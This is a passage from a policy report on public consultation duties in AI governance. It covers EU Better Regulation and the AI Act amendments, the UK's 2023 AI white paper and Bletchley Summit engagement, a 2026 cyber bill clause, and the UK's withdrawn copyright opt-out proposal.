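The majority did not find that the pollution limits were wrong. Even when a court's final ruling sets a rule aside for poor reasoning, the agency can often reissue the rule with a better explanation, much as British ministers did with nuclear power.

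A request for information does not propose a rule, so there is no final rule in which the agency would have to answer comments. The Act also exempts guidance and general statements of policy, and it lets agencies skip the comment round when they have good cause, such as an emergency. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, and a White House plan that only sets goals for the government does not bind anyone outside it. The White House could therefore request comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan and publish the plan without replying to them. If an agency later turns part of such a plan into a binding rule, the duty to answer comments applies to that rule.

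### The European Union

Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU's institutions to let citizens and associations make their views known. It also requires the European Commission, which drafts nearly all EU laws, to "carry out broad consultations with parties concerned". The article does not specify how long a consultation must last or whether respondents must get a reply.

The European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines say that if a proposal is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has a choice of policies, it should compare the options in an impact assessment and hold a public consultation, which normally lasts 12 weeks. The guidelines allow exceptions for "political urgency". They did not define that term when the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, examined three fast-tracked sets of proposals.

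The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) found maladministration. The proposals concerned farm subsidies, migrant smuggling and companies' duties to check their supply chains, and the Commission had prepared all of them without an impact assessment:

- **Farm subsidies.** After farmers' protests, the Commission consulted the four main farming organisations and deliberately left out environmental groups, whose views it said it already knew. It published the supporting evidence seven months after the changes had become law.
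- **Migrant smuggling.** For one of the two proposals, the official explanation gave no reason at all for the missing assessment.
- **Supply chains.** The only record of the decision to skip the assessment was an email from a senior official that gave no reasons. The Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

The Commission replied that the guidelines are not binding law. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, cited EU court rulings that public bodies limit their own discretion when they publish rules of conduct, and may not depart from those rules without good reasons. But she can only recommend changes, and the courts have been lenient with lawmakers. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a firearms law that the Commission had proposed without an impact assessment, partly because the lawmakers had enough information from other sources.

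In April 2026 the Commission listed what it would consider when judging urgency, including crises, legal deadlines and "political context creating a need for urgent action". It also promised to record and explain exceptions. Under its fast-track procedure, people would take part mainly through a call for evidence, which invites comments before the Commission has settled on its options. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases that June, but the Ombudsman doubted that a call for evidence was enough, because she thought people should also be able to comment on the Commission's preferred options. She also found "political context" too vague. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, points out that the April plan would let the Commission cut up to six weeks from the standard 12-week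 consultation.

### The amendments to the AI Act

The Commission was already using a call for evidence in this way when it prepared to amend the AI Act. It described the process in a memorandum that the Estonian Government Office circulated as *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (Riigikantselei, 2025). In spring 2025, three consultations on AI strategy, cybersecurity and data included questions about simplifying digital rules and together received 718 responses. A four-week call for evidence on the whole package of digital changes, from 16 September to 14 October, received 513. The Commission also surveyed small businesses, 106 of which replied, and held many private meetings. It published its proposal on 19 November, five weeks after the call closed.

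The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment. Its reason this time was that the amendments were technical and left no policy options it could usefully compare, not that they were urgent. That is hard to accept, given that respondents disagreed about one of the central choices. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that several business representatives wanted to change the timetable for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, while charities and citizens disputed the need for a change. Small businesses asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law. Niestadt calls the consultations "quite brief".

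The Commission proposed a delay, as the business representatives had wanted, but that doesn't show they caused it. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were already late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, before the call for evidence opened.

The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and they entered into force on 27 July (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most of the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

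The Commission had wanted the rules to start by those two dates at the latest, and earlier if the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked for both dates to be fixed, and the final law fixed them. The association would score well on preference attainment, but Parliament said the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty, which lawmakers could have wanted to avoid without any lobbying.

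The final law also bans AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. That ban was not among the main changes the Commission had proposed, so the autumn call for evidence gave people little reason to comment on it. A US agency that added a new prohibition so late might have had to hold another comment round, but the EU's legislators did not have to.

### Do legal duties improve decisions?

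Critics say these duties produce defensive paperwork. English councils have reason to worry about legal challenges, because most court cases about spending cuts include a complaint about consultation, as Clayton observes in *There is no alternative*. Local Government Lawyer compares the law to the bog in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, where a false step means death. An official who fears a lawsuit may write a long document that protects the council in court but doesn't help anyone make the decision. *Ohio v. EPA* gives American officials a similar reason to answer every conceivable objection. Legal risk can also push the real discussion to an earlier stage, as it did with the air pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues studied.

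Delay is the other main complaint. The nuclear ruling delayed the British government by eleven months and led to the same policy. The Commission defended its fast-tracked farm proposal by pointing out that Parliament and the member states had adopted it within two months, almost unchanged. That shows the proposal had political support, but it is weak proof of the proposal's quality, because lawmakers voted before the Commission had published its evidence.

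The evidence that these duties slow governments down in general is weaker than the complaints suggest. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined rules that the US Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990, and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence that procedure had seriously hampered rulemaking. These rules predate frontier AI by decades, and an agency that moves fast enough for land management may still be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Saravakos (2026), in *Speed Over Substance*, argues that the Commission, in planning faster procedures, has misdiagnosed the problem with EU lawmaking.

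The AI Act does not clearly support either side. The Commission carried out an impact assessment for the original law, but according to Niestadt it has since said that several compliance costs could be higher than it had estimated. The assessment also did not prevent a timetable that depended on standards that had not yet been written. However, Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models, which covers frontier AI, after the Commission's 2021 proposal, so respondents to the original consultation could not comment on it.

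These cases show that a duty to consult can force officials to disclose costs, alternatives and reasons, which opponents can then use. None of them shows that the duty led to a better policy. It seems most likely to change a decision when officials have overlooked a fact or a side effect, and least likely when ministers have already committed to a goal. For frontier AI, where officials often know less than the companies, overlooked facts may be common enough to justify some delay for consultation.

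### Which duties apply to frontier AI?

| Instrument | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | No duty | No duty, unless ministers promised to consult | No specific duty |
| Codes and guidance | Usually no duty, because the Act exempts guidance | Depends on the statute behind the code | The AI Office may invite developers and others to help draft codes under the AI Act, but need not answer each of them |
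| Legislation | No duty on Congress | No duty on Parliament | The Commission must consult before it proposes a law; Parliament and the member states need not consult on their amendments |
| Binding agency rules | Federal agencies must answer significant comments | The Gunning principles apply where there is a duty to consult | The Commission usually publishes drafts for four weeks of feedback, with exceptions |

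State law can be stricter. A California agency making a regulation must summarise each objection to the proposal and explain either how it changed the text in response or why it did not. The state's frontier AI law requires the Department of Technology to consider stakeholders' input but does not require a response.

Developers have no duty to consult the public on their own safety plans, and the voluntary Joint Commitment of October 2026 does not require consultation either. In the EU, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026 and pointed developers to the code of practice instead. Groups that objected to how the code was drafted could complain to the Ombudsman, but they had no right to a reply to each of their comments.

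Technical standards fall largely outside these duties too, because private bodies write them. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an inquiry into the European standards for AI. The inquiry began after a civil society group complained that the standards bodies do not publish minutes of their meetings and do not have to name the people who draft the standards.

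## What did the UK's 2023 public-input drive change?

The British government asked for views on AI policy twice in 2023. From 29 March to 21 June it held a public consultation on its AI white paper, which set out its proposed policy. In September and October it gathered opinions ahead of the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The two exercises overlapped because ministers did not reply to the white paper responses until February 2024, three months after the summit.

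### The white paper consultation

The Conservative government of the time proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful outcomes. A "central function" inside government would monitor risks across the economy and help the regulators coordinate. The government did not want a general AI law or a new AI regulator.

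According to the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), the consultation covered seven topics: the principles, the central function, a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, support for businesses and consumers, legal responsibility along the supply chain, a scheme for testing new products under supervision, and foundation models, including frontier models. Developers train foundation models on vast amounts of data and adapt them to many tasks.

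Officials received 409 written responses from companies, unions, charities, universities, regulators and members of the public. They also spoke with 364 people at roundtables, workshops and individual meetings, including some for groups they seldom heard from, such as marginalised communities and small firms. The figure of 409 is safer than the 545 respondents some accounts report, because 545 matches neither the government's count of written responses nor the total for both groups, which is 773 if nobody took part twice.

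The wording of the 33 questions affects what we can learn from the answers. One question was whether a legal duty would "clarify and strengthen" regulators' mandates while keeping the approach flexible. Respondents could agree whether they wanted the duty at once or thought it would be useful in five years' time. Most did agree, but we can't infer from this how many wanted ministers to act straight away.

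### What ministers changed

The UK government replied in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which summarises the answers by topic and gives the government's view on each.

| Subject | White paper, March 2023 | What respondents said | Government position, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Five, for existing regulators to apply | Over half thought they would cover the key risks if put into practice well; some wanted additions such as human rights and sustainability | The same five |
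| Central function | A new unit to monitor risks and coordinate regulators | Wide support | Team recruited; steering committee due by spring 2024 |
| Legal duty on regulators | None at first, but expected after a trial period | Most agreed it would strengthen regulators' mandates | Still none; ministers would evaluate whether it was necessary |
| Redress for harm | Existing legal routes | Most thought these inadequate | Existing routes, with more work on who should be liable |
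| Developers of the most capable models | No special rules, but the question stayed under review | About a third wanted extra statutory measures of some kind to make the whole framework work | A case for binding rules in future, with no bill or date |

The principles did not change, but ministers explained why. They declined to add human rights and sustainability because regulators must already follow laws that protect both, and they argued that the existing wording covered operational resilience. Respondents who disagreed could at least see the reasoning and challenge it.

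The central function is harder to credit to the public. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote in her foreword that the government had set it up "building on feedback from the consultation", but the white paper had already proposed it. Support from respondents may have helped officials get money and staff for the unit, though nothing in the government's account suggests that they would otherwise have dropped it.

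The consultation is more likely to have influenced the £10 million that ministers announced to help regulators build up their AI expertise. Nearly a quarter of those who answered the question about a legal duty had warned that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. But ministers had also recently promised to look at specialist skills in regulators, after a separate review of technology regulation by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. The consultation probably strengthened an existing argument inside government.

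Most respondents thought that requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI would improve transparency. Ministers made an existing disclosure standard compulsory for government departments but did not place a similar requirement on companies.

Ministers most clearly declined to follow the majority on the legal duty. In the white paper, they had said they expected to introduce one after a trial period. In their reply they repeated this, but added that they would first evaluate whether a duty was "necessary and effective". They cited respondents who feared that a rushed duty would disrupt innovation, but also reported that most respondents saw value in a duty, so readers could tell that ministers had given more weight to the minority's concerns.

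Donelan's foreword is more positive than the detailed chapters. She wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the government's approach, as did many academics and charities. She did not mention there that most respondents considered the existing routes to redress inadequate.

Ministers illustrated the problem with redress using a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, that buys a recruitment tool from another company. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate because its maker built it on a foreign foundation model trained on biased hiring records. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, though it is the company least able to fix the model. Some respondents had asked for an AI ombudsman to handle such complaints, but ministers offered further analysis of liability instead.

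### Where the case for binding rules came from

The largest change concerned developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In February 2024 ministers accepted that regulating each use of AI separately could miss serious risks from these models, because a single flaw might cause harm in many sectors at once and no existing regulator was responsible for the whole model. They argued that every country would eventually want some binding rules. The UK's rules would apply to a small number of companies, selected by a combination of computing power and tested capabilities.

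The consultation may have contributed to this. Officials had asked about foundation models and legal responsibility, and ministers wrote that their next questions built on the evidence they received.

The summit and developments in AI explain the change at least as well. Ministers acknowledged incorporating the summit's achievements and themes from the engagement before it. They also cited a government paper on frontier risks, written for the summit, and noted that the United States had started requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models. Their description of the models they had in mind closely follows the definition of "frontier AI" that officials wrote for the summit. That suggests the summit did more than the consultation to draw attention to this small group of companies, although respondents who had asked for legislation made the new position easier to defend.

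It was also only a change in the government's thinking. Ministers would consider legislation only if they judged existing safeguards inadequate and had found targeted measures that would work. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and be confident that a law would not unduly harm innovation or competition. They set no date for deciding whether these conditions had been met. Companies that opposed legislation and campaigners who hoped for a later law could both accept this position.

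### The engagement before Bletchley

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and announced the summit in June. In late August, Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups. The following week, on 4 September, the UK government published five objectives for the summit and launched what it called "formal engagement". The objectives were:

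- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for international collaboration on safety
- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint safety research
- a demonstration of how safe AI could be used for good

The government said these objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation" and would frame the discussion at the summit. Most people who took part in the later events therefore gave their views after the government had chosen the subject.

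Officials organised 24 events between September and the summit, and hundreds of people came. Ministers attended most of the events, and the government also took questions on LinkedIn and X. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary dated 31 October, lists six partners: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the trade association techUK and the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs. These partners could easily reach scientists, scholars and technology firms, but none was a trade union, a consumer body or a group representing people whom AI systems had harmed.

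The government acknowledged that it did not ask participants for evidence or try to establish whether they agreed with one another. A point in its summary may reflect the views of many participants or "valuable insight from at least one participant", and readers can't tell which. They therefore can't use the summary to judge how strongly participants felt about any subject or whether the agenda matched their priorities.

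It does show that officials heard about much more than frontier risks. Participants broadly agreed that the risks on the agenda were important, but they also raised bias, disinformation, job losses, autonomous weapons, monopoly power, and the danger that complex rules would favour large technology companies over small ones. Several points were about participation itself, such as the need to hear from the public and involve social scientists.

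### What the summit took up

The government published the programme before it released the summary. Most of the programme followed the September objectives. One round table on the opening day covered the risks of integrating frontier AI into society, including its effects on elections, bias, crime and global inequality. The other discussions of risk covered deliberate misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of human control. The programme therefore gave some space to participants' wider concerns, but as effects of the most advanced models, not of the simpler systems that employers and public bodies were already using.

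At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that human rights, fairness, bias and privacy needed attention, and warned that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to work together on the science of these risks and on policies to manage them. The Declaration contained no binding rules for companies and no specific plan to deal with job losses or market power.

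All this is close to the objectives of 4 September, so comparing the two provides little evidence that the 24 events changed the outcome. The language on rights and bias is weak evidence of influence, because governments had used similar language in earlier international agreements on AI, and many of those governments negotiated this text.

The international scientific report on AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later chaired, is the result that most closely matches a request. According to the October summary, participants wanted a clearer picture of the evidence, and a synthesis of research from around the world would help. But Sunak had proposed such a report in a speech on 26 October, five days before the summary's date. The events may have encouraged him, or officials may have highlighted a comment that supported a plan they already had. Only internal papers from September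 and early October could show which explanation is right.

The government also pointed to its new AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models, as a response to concerns participants had raised. The institute was to examine social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks. In February 2025 the next government, led by Labour, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, so any influence participants had on that part of its remit lasted little more than a year.

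### Critics of the summit and the government's defence

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated it. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They said it focused on remote risks while algorithms were already getting people fired and unfairly profiling loan applicants. They also argued that a handful of large companies were gaining too much influence over the rules.

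People without an invitation to the summit could attend the AI Fringe, a week of public events in London where a lottery-selected People's Panel on AI also met. After the summit, civil society participants from the summit and the Fringe issued a joint communique urging governments to regulate existing harms, to stop treating a narrow part of the industry as the main source of expertise, and to include more people from outside wealthy countries. The Ada Lovelace Institute and several other independent organisations had attended the summit, so the complaint was about how few such groups took part and what they could discuss.

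The government had a reasonable case for a narrow agenda. The summit lasted two days and had few places. Officials argued that dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, could cross borders and needed international action. They also noted that the United Nations, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on AI, so the summit could address a neglected subject. A narrow agenda may also have made it easier for rivals such as China and the United States to sign the same text.

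This argument justifies choosing frontier risks. It is a weaker reason for excluding people, because unions and rights groups can offer useful views on who would bear those risks and how companies treat staff who report them. It also fits badly with the government's description of its engagement as an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue to inform global action". Officials never named an agenda item they had added or dropped because of the 24 events. They were open about the focus on frontier AI, but they implied that people had more influence over the summit than the evidence supports.

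### The law that did not arrive

In their February 2024 reply, ministers promised more engagement. They planned to consult selected groups on a register of AI risks, discuss rules for highly capable models with experts that summer, and publish an update on those rules by the end of the year. The Conservatives lost power in July 2024, before most of this was due.

Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. This was firmer than the Conservatives' position, though it covered much the same companies. Ministers had spoken of legislating since 2024 but had still not introduced the promised bill by September 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*).

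In the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run both exercises. In July, peers demanded to know how this would affect AI funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). By October, the AI minister was issuing policy statements through the Cabinet Office, and a taskforce reporting to the prime minister was leading the wider work. A commitment made in a consultation response is easily lost in such changes because no statute obliges the next government to carry it out.

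The clearest example is the central function, which had wide support in 2023 and which ministers said in 2024 they were making good progress in setting up. But in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and found that no single body coordinated AI regulation. That does not prove the unit had closed, but it evidently was not doing what respondents had hoped for. The committee also found that people harmed by AI could not always get redress and that developers could too easily pass liability to organisations using their systems. Respondents had complained about redress three years earlier, and ministers had themselves described the liability problem with their fictional accountancy firm.

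### The October 2026 clause

When the government did seek new powers over AI companies, it put them in a bill on another subject. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. The sequence was quick:

- **4 September 2026.** Ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.
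- **7 September.** Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.
- **12 October.** The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-enabled cyber attacks and loss of control.
- **19 October.** The government tabled its amendment.

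Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", but did not mention the public, unions or charities. Officials may have held private talks, as they often do, but a week was far too short for an open written consultation. The 2023 white paper was open for comment for 12 weeks.

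Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected to the clause's scope and to how quickly it was moving. In her reading, it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith pointed out that the government had introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it.

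Smith accepts that the government has a role in reducing AI risks, but she worries about access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. Britain has no frontier developer, so a rule that led companies to hold back models could weaken the cyber defences it was meant to strengthen. A consultation would have let developers, hospitals and energy firms say how likely that was before the government asked for the power.

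The government did plan to hear from some of them later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that industry consultation and secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an Act, would follow the amendment. Companies could therefore influence how the powers worked, which may matter a great deal to them, but only after Parliament had decided whether the powers should exist. Nobody had promised civil society the same opportunity.

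The best defence of this approach is urgency. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials warned that an incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The bill was already before Parliament, and waiting for a separate AI law might have taken years. But ministers had already described the risks of agents in February 2024 and asked what powers a regulator would need, leaving more than two and a half years to publish a proposal.

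The order of events suggests that incidents and pressure from Parliament did more to produce the clause than the 2023 responses did. Peers' demands may have led ministers to act sooner, although Howse's report shows that ministers were already considering new powers by the time Kelly wrote about them.

### *Guardrails for growth*

Meanwhile, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was gathering evidence on the same questions. On 13 October 2026 it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The next day it announced a long-term inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) and promised to assess the protections proposed for the cyber bill against what witnesses said. The government tabled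 its clause five days later, so the committee's conclusions came too late to shape the first draft.

The committee published them on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs concluded that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They identified ten gaps, several of which closely resemble questions that ministers had asked in February 2024:

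| Ministers' question, February 2024 | Gap the committee found, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which risks should regulation address, and at what threshold? | No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds |
| What new regulatory powers are needed? | No statutory power to gain access to models |
| When might it be necessary to pause development? | No power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Should some capabilities trigger controls on open release? | Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
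| Does the law on liability need updating? | Inadequate liability and redress |

The committee also found no mandatory incident reporting, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and too little protection for whistleblowers. Its finding on access to models may seem inconsistent with the broad powers Smith saw in the October clause. A likely explanation is that the clause covers developers as suppliers to essential services and depends on detailed rules still to come, whereas the committee wanted a framework for frontier AI as a whole.

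The results of Bletchley were also fragile, as the efforts to keep access to models show. In 2023 leading companies pledged to give the new institute priority access to their systems, but in October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to retain pre-release access. They succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon among other models. But the committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee future access, or any action if a company and the government disagreed about whether a model was safe.

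The MPs recommended targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They also opened a call for evidence on that convention, which they want the UK to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Ministers customarily answer such reports within two months, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by mid-January 2027.

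## Why did the UK drop its preferred option on AI and copyright?

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train their models on copyright works unless the owners objected. It withdrew the proposal in March 2026, after a public consultation. This case is a better test of whether consultation responses can change a government's preferred policy than the 2023 white paper, which ministers kept mostly intact after consulting on it.

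Developers copy works when they train a model, and in the UK anyone who copies a protected work needs a licence unless an exception applies. The existing exception for data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material) covers only non-commercial research. Most developers of leading models train them abroad, where UK copyright law does not apply to the copying.

The Conservatives had already tried to change this. They consulted in 2021 and at first decided on a copyright exception for any purpose, which owners could not opt out of, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). They later abandoned it. Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, report that an attempt to broker an industry code of practice also failed.

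### The four options

The UK's Labour government consulted for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Its consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set out three aims. Copyright owners should be able to control the use of their work and charge for it, developers should have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material, and everyone should be able to find out what had gone into a model. The paper compared four options.

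| Option | What it would mean | Ministers' view in 2024 | Share of online respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Developers need a licence unless an existing, narrow exception applies | Would prolong legal uncertainty for both sides | 7% |
| 1. Licences in all cases | Developers need a licence for all training on copyright works, and cannot avoid this by training abroad | Would make the UK less competitive and might keep some models out | 88% |
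| 2. Broad exception | Developers may train on anything they can lawfully access | Would leave owners without control or payment | 0.5% |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out | As option 2, except for works whose owners have reserved their rights; developers must be open about their sources | Preferred | 3% |

Ministers saw option 3 as a compromise. A news publisher, for example, could reserve its rights and sell licences, while developers could use other material freely. The EU already had a similar rule, so many companies knew the idea. Ministers promised not to introduce the exception without transparency measures and workable opt-out tools.

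The wording of the consultation paper suggested that ministers had largely made up their minds. The first question was whether option 3 was the most likely to meet the three aims, and many later questions were about how to run it. Ministers wrote that they would use responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach". The Gunning principles allow a government to consult on a preferred option, and ministers also said in the paper that they had not decided the exact form of any legislation. Still, a sceptical reader in December 2024 could reasonably have expected the consultation to be for show.

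### Who responded

The government received a little over 11,500 responses. Its progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that 10,112 came through the online survey and over 1,400 by email. More than 3,000 were template responses.

After the consultation closed, the government promised that people would read every response without using AI. The Intellectual Property Office assigned about 80 officials and analysts to read them, an average of roughly 144 responses each. For each question, they noted the themes raised and whether respondents were for or against. They also recorded more detailed proposals, and found that people who wanted licensing often wanted developers to disclose their training material too.

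The percentages in the table cover only the online survey. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials also added the preferences stated in emails, which brought the totals to 81 percent for option 1, 10 percent for option 0 and 3 percent for option 3. Option 1 fell by seven points even though there were few emails, so only about a third of them can have named it. But on either count, more than 90 percent of respondents chose an option without a new exception.

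Options 0 and 1 were also more similar than they look, because many supporters of option 1 were satisfied with existing copyright law and wanted help enforcing it, mainly through disclosure.

None of these figures measures public opinion, because respondents selected themselves. Most came from the creative industries and had a direct financial interest in the outcome. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred option 2 or 3. The government also cautioned that the AI users who replied might not reflect the full range of sectors that use AI. Its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that a quarter of UK firms had adopted some form of AI by January 2026. But a firm that uses a chatbot to draft invoices has little reason to answer a long survey about copyright.

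Research on mass comment campaigns suggests that template responses carry less weight than detailed ones, but template responses do not explain the result. Even if 3,000 of them had all backed option 1 and officials had discarded them, about 74 percent of the remaining responses would still have backed it.

### The trouble with opting out

Respondents' arguments may have damaged option 3 more than the percentages did. Creators objected in principle to having to refuse permission instead of being asked for it, and they also said the system would not work. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away. But the file covers a website rather than a particular work, so it doesn't help a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's sites.

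Oliver Ilott, then the government's interim director general for AI, described a similar problem to a House of Lords committee in January 2026 (Communications and Digital Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2026). If a blogger quotes a paragraph from a novel in a review, nothing in the page's code marks the paragraph as the novelist's. A developer who copies the page therefore cannot tell whether the novelist has opted out.

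Several AI developers opposed option 3 for the opposite reason. They thought engineers could make opting out easy and most copyright owners would then opt out, leaving too little material to justify training in the UK. OpenAI also feared having to recheck its data for new opt-outs before every training run. But Google supported a modified version of option 3, and some members of the trade association techUK called the option the minimum needed to stay competitive.

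The proposal's effect therefore depended on how many owners would opt out, which nobody could predict. If opting out was difficult, few would do it and option 3 would work much like option 2. If it was easy, developers would need licences for most valuable works, much as they already did. Ministers had offered owners control over their works and developers access to them, but making it easier to opt out would strengthen owners' control at the expense of developers' access.

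### The artists and the House of Lords

Meanwhile, musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney were campaigning against the government. Their allies in the House of Lords used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then going through Parliament, to press the case. In late January 2025, four weeks before the consultation closed, peers voted by 145 to 126 for amendments from Beeban Kidron, a film director and digital rights campaigner, as Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025) reported.

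MPs removed the amendments, and peers repeatedly put versions of them back. Peers defeated the government for the third time by 287 votes to 118 (The Independent, *Government suffers third defeat over copyright protection against AI*), and again on 2 June by 242 to 116 (PYMNTS, *UK Government Again Fails to Advance Data Bill in Parliament*, 2025).

Peers proposed amendments to make AI companies disclose what they had used for training. The bill did not originally deal with AI and copyright, although a minister complained in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief that a newspaper had called it "The AI Bill" and said it would let technology companies use copyrighted material. The government opposed the amendments, arguing that they would pre-empt the unfinished consultation, as the BBC's *Peers demand more protection from AI for creatives* reported. Yet over 90 percent of those who answered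 the relevant question in that consultation wanted developers to disclose their sources.

The bill passed in June 2025 without the disclosure duty. Instead, ministers had to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report with proposals on disclosure, licensing and enforcement. At the final stage the government cut its own deadline from 12 months to nine, as the amendments in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) show. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) called these duties "much watered down" compared with what peers had sought. But ministers, who had given no date for replying to the consultation, now had to reply by 18 March 2026 and reconsider the options they had rejected.

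### What the economic evidence added

Supporters of an exception argued that it would bring investment to Britain. The UK government could not quantify the costs or benefits of any option. Officials knew of no frontier model being trained in a UK data centre, and they noted that energy prices and computing capacity also affect where companies locate. An exception might therefore have weakened the position of British creators without attracting much training.

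Rights holders made the same case. The Copyright Agency, which represents them and so also has an interest, published *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026). The article promoted a critique of three studies by supporters of an exception. According to the article, the studies wrongly treated copyright as the main obstacle to AI growth.

The evidence for option 1 was not much stronger. If models trained abroad had to meet British licensing rules, some developers might delay releasing them in the UK or withdraw altogether. The relative size of the creative industries and the AI sector does not settle the matter either. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024 and the AI sector about £12 billion, but £62 billion of the creative total came from IT and software, including AI services.

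### How much did the consultation contribute?

The UK government said it withdrew its preference because of the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. At the January hearing, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had already told the Communications and Digital Committee that starting with a preferred option had been a mistake, and that the opt-out posed challenges ministers "had not anticipated or fully understood" before they consulted.

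Nandy probably overstated how much ministers had learned from the responses. The 2024 paper had already described the limits of robots.txt and said that the EU's opt-out was unclear in practice. The political opposition was also obvious before officials could have read most of the responses. The Conservatives had dropped their exception after their consultation had ended and they had announced a decision, which suggests that pressure from outside a consultation can be enough to change a policy. A change of minister may also have helped. Peter Kyle was science secretary during the consultation, and his successor, Liz Kendall, had less reason to defend his plan and spoke of a "reset".

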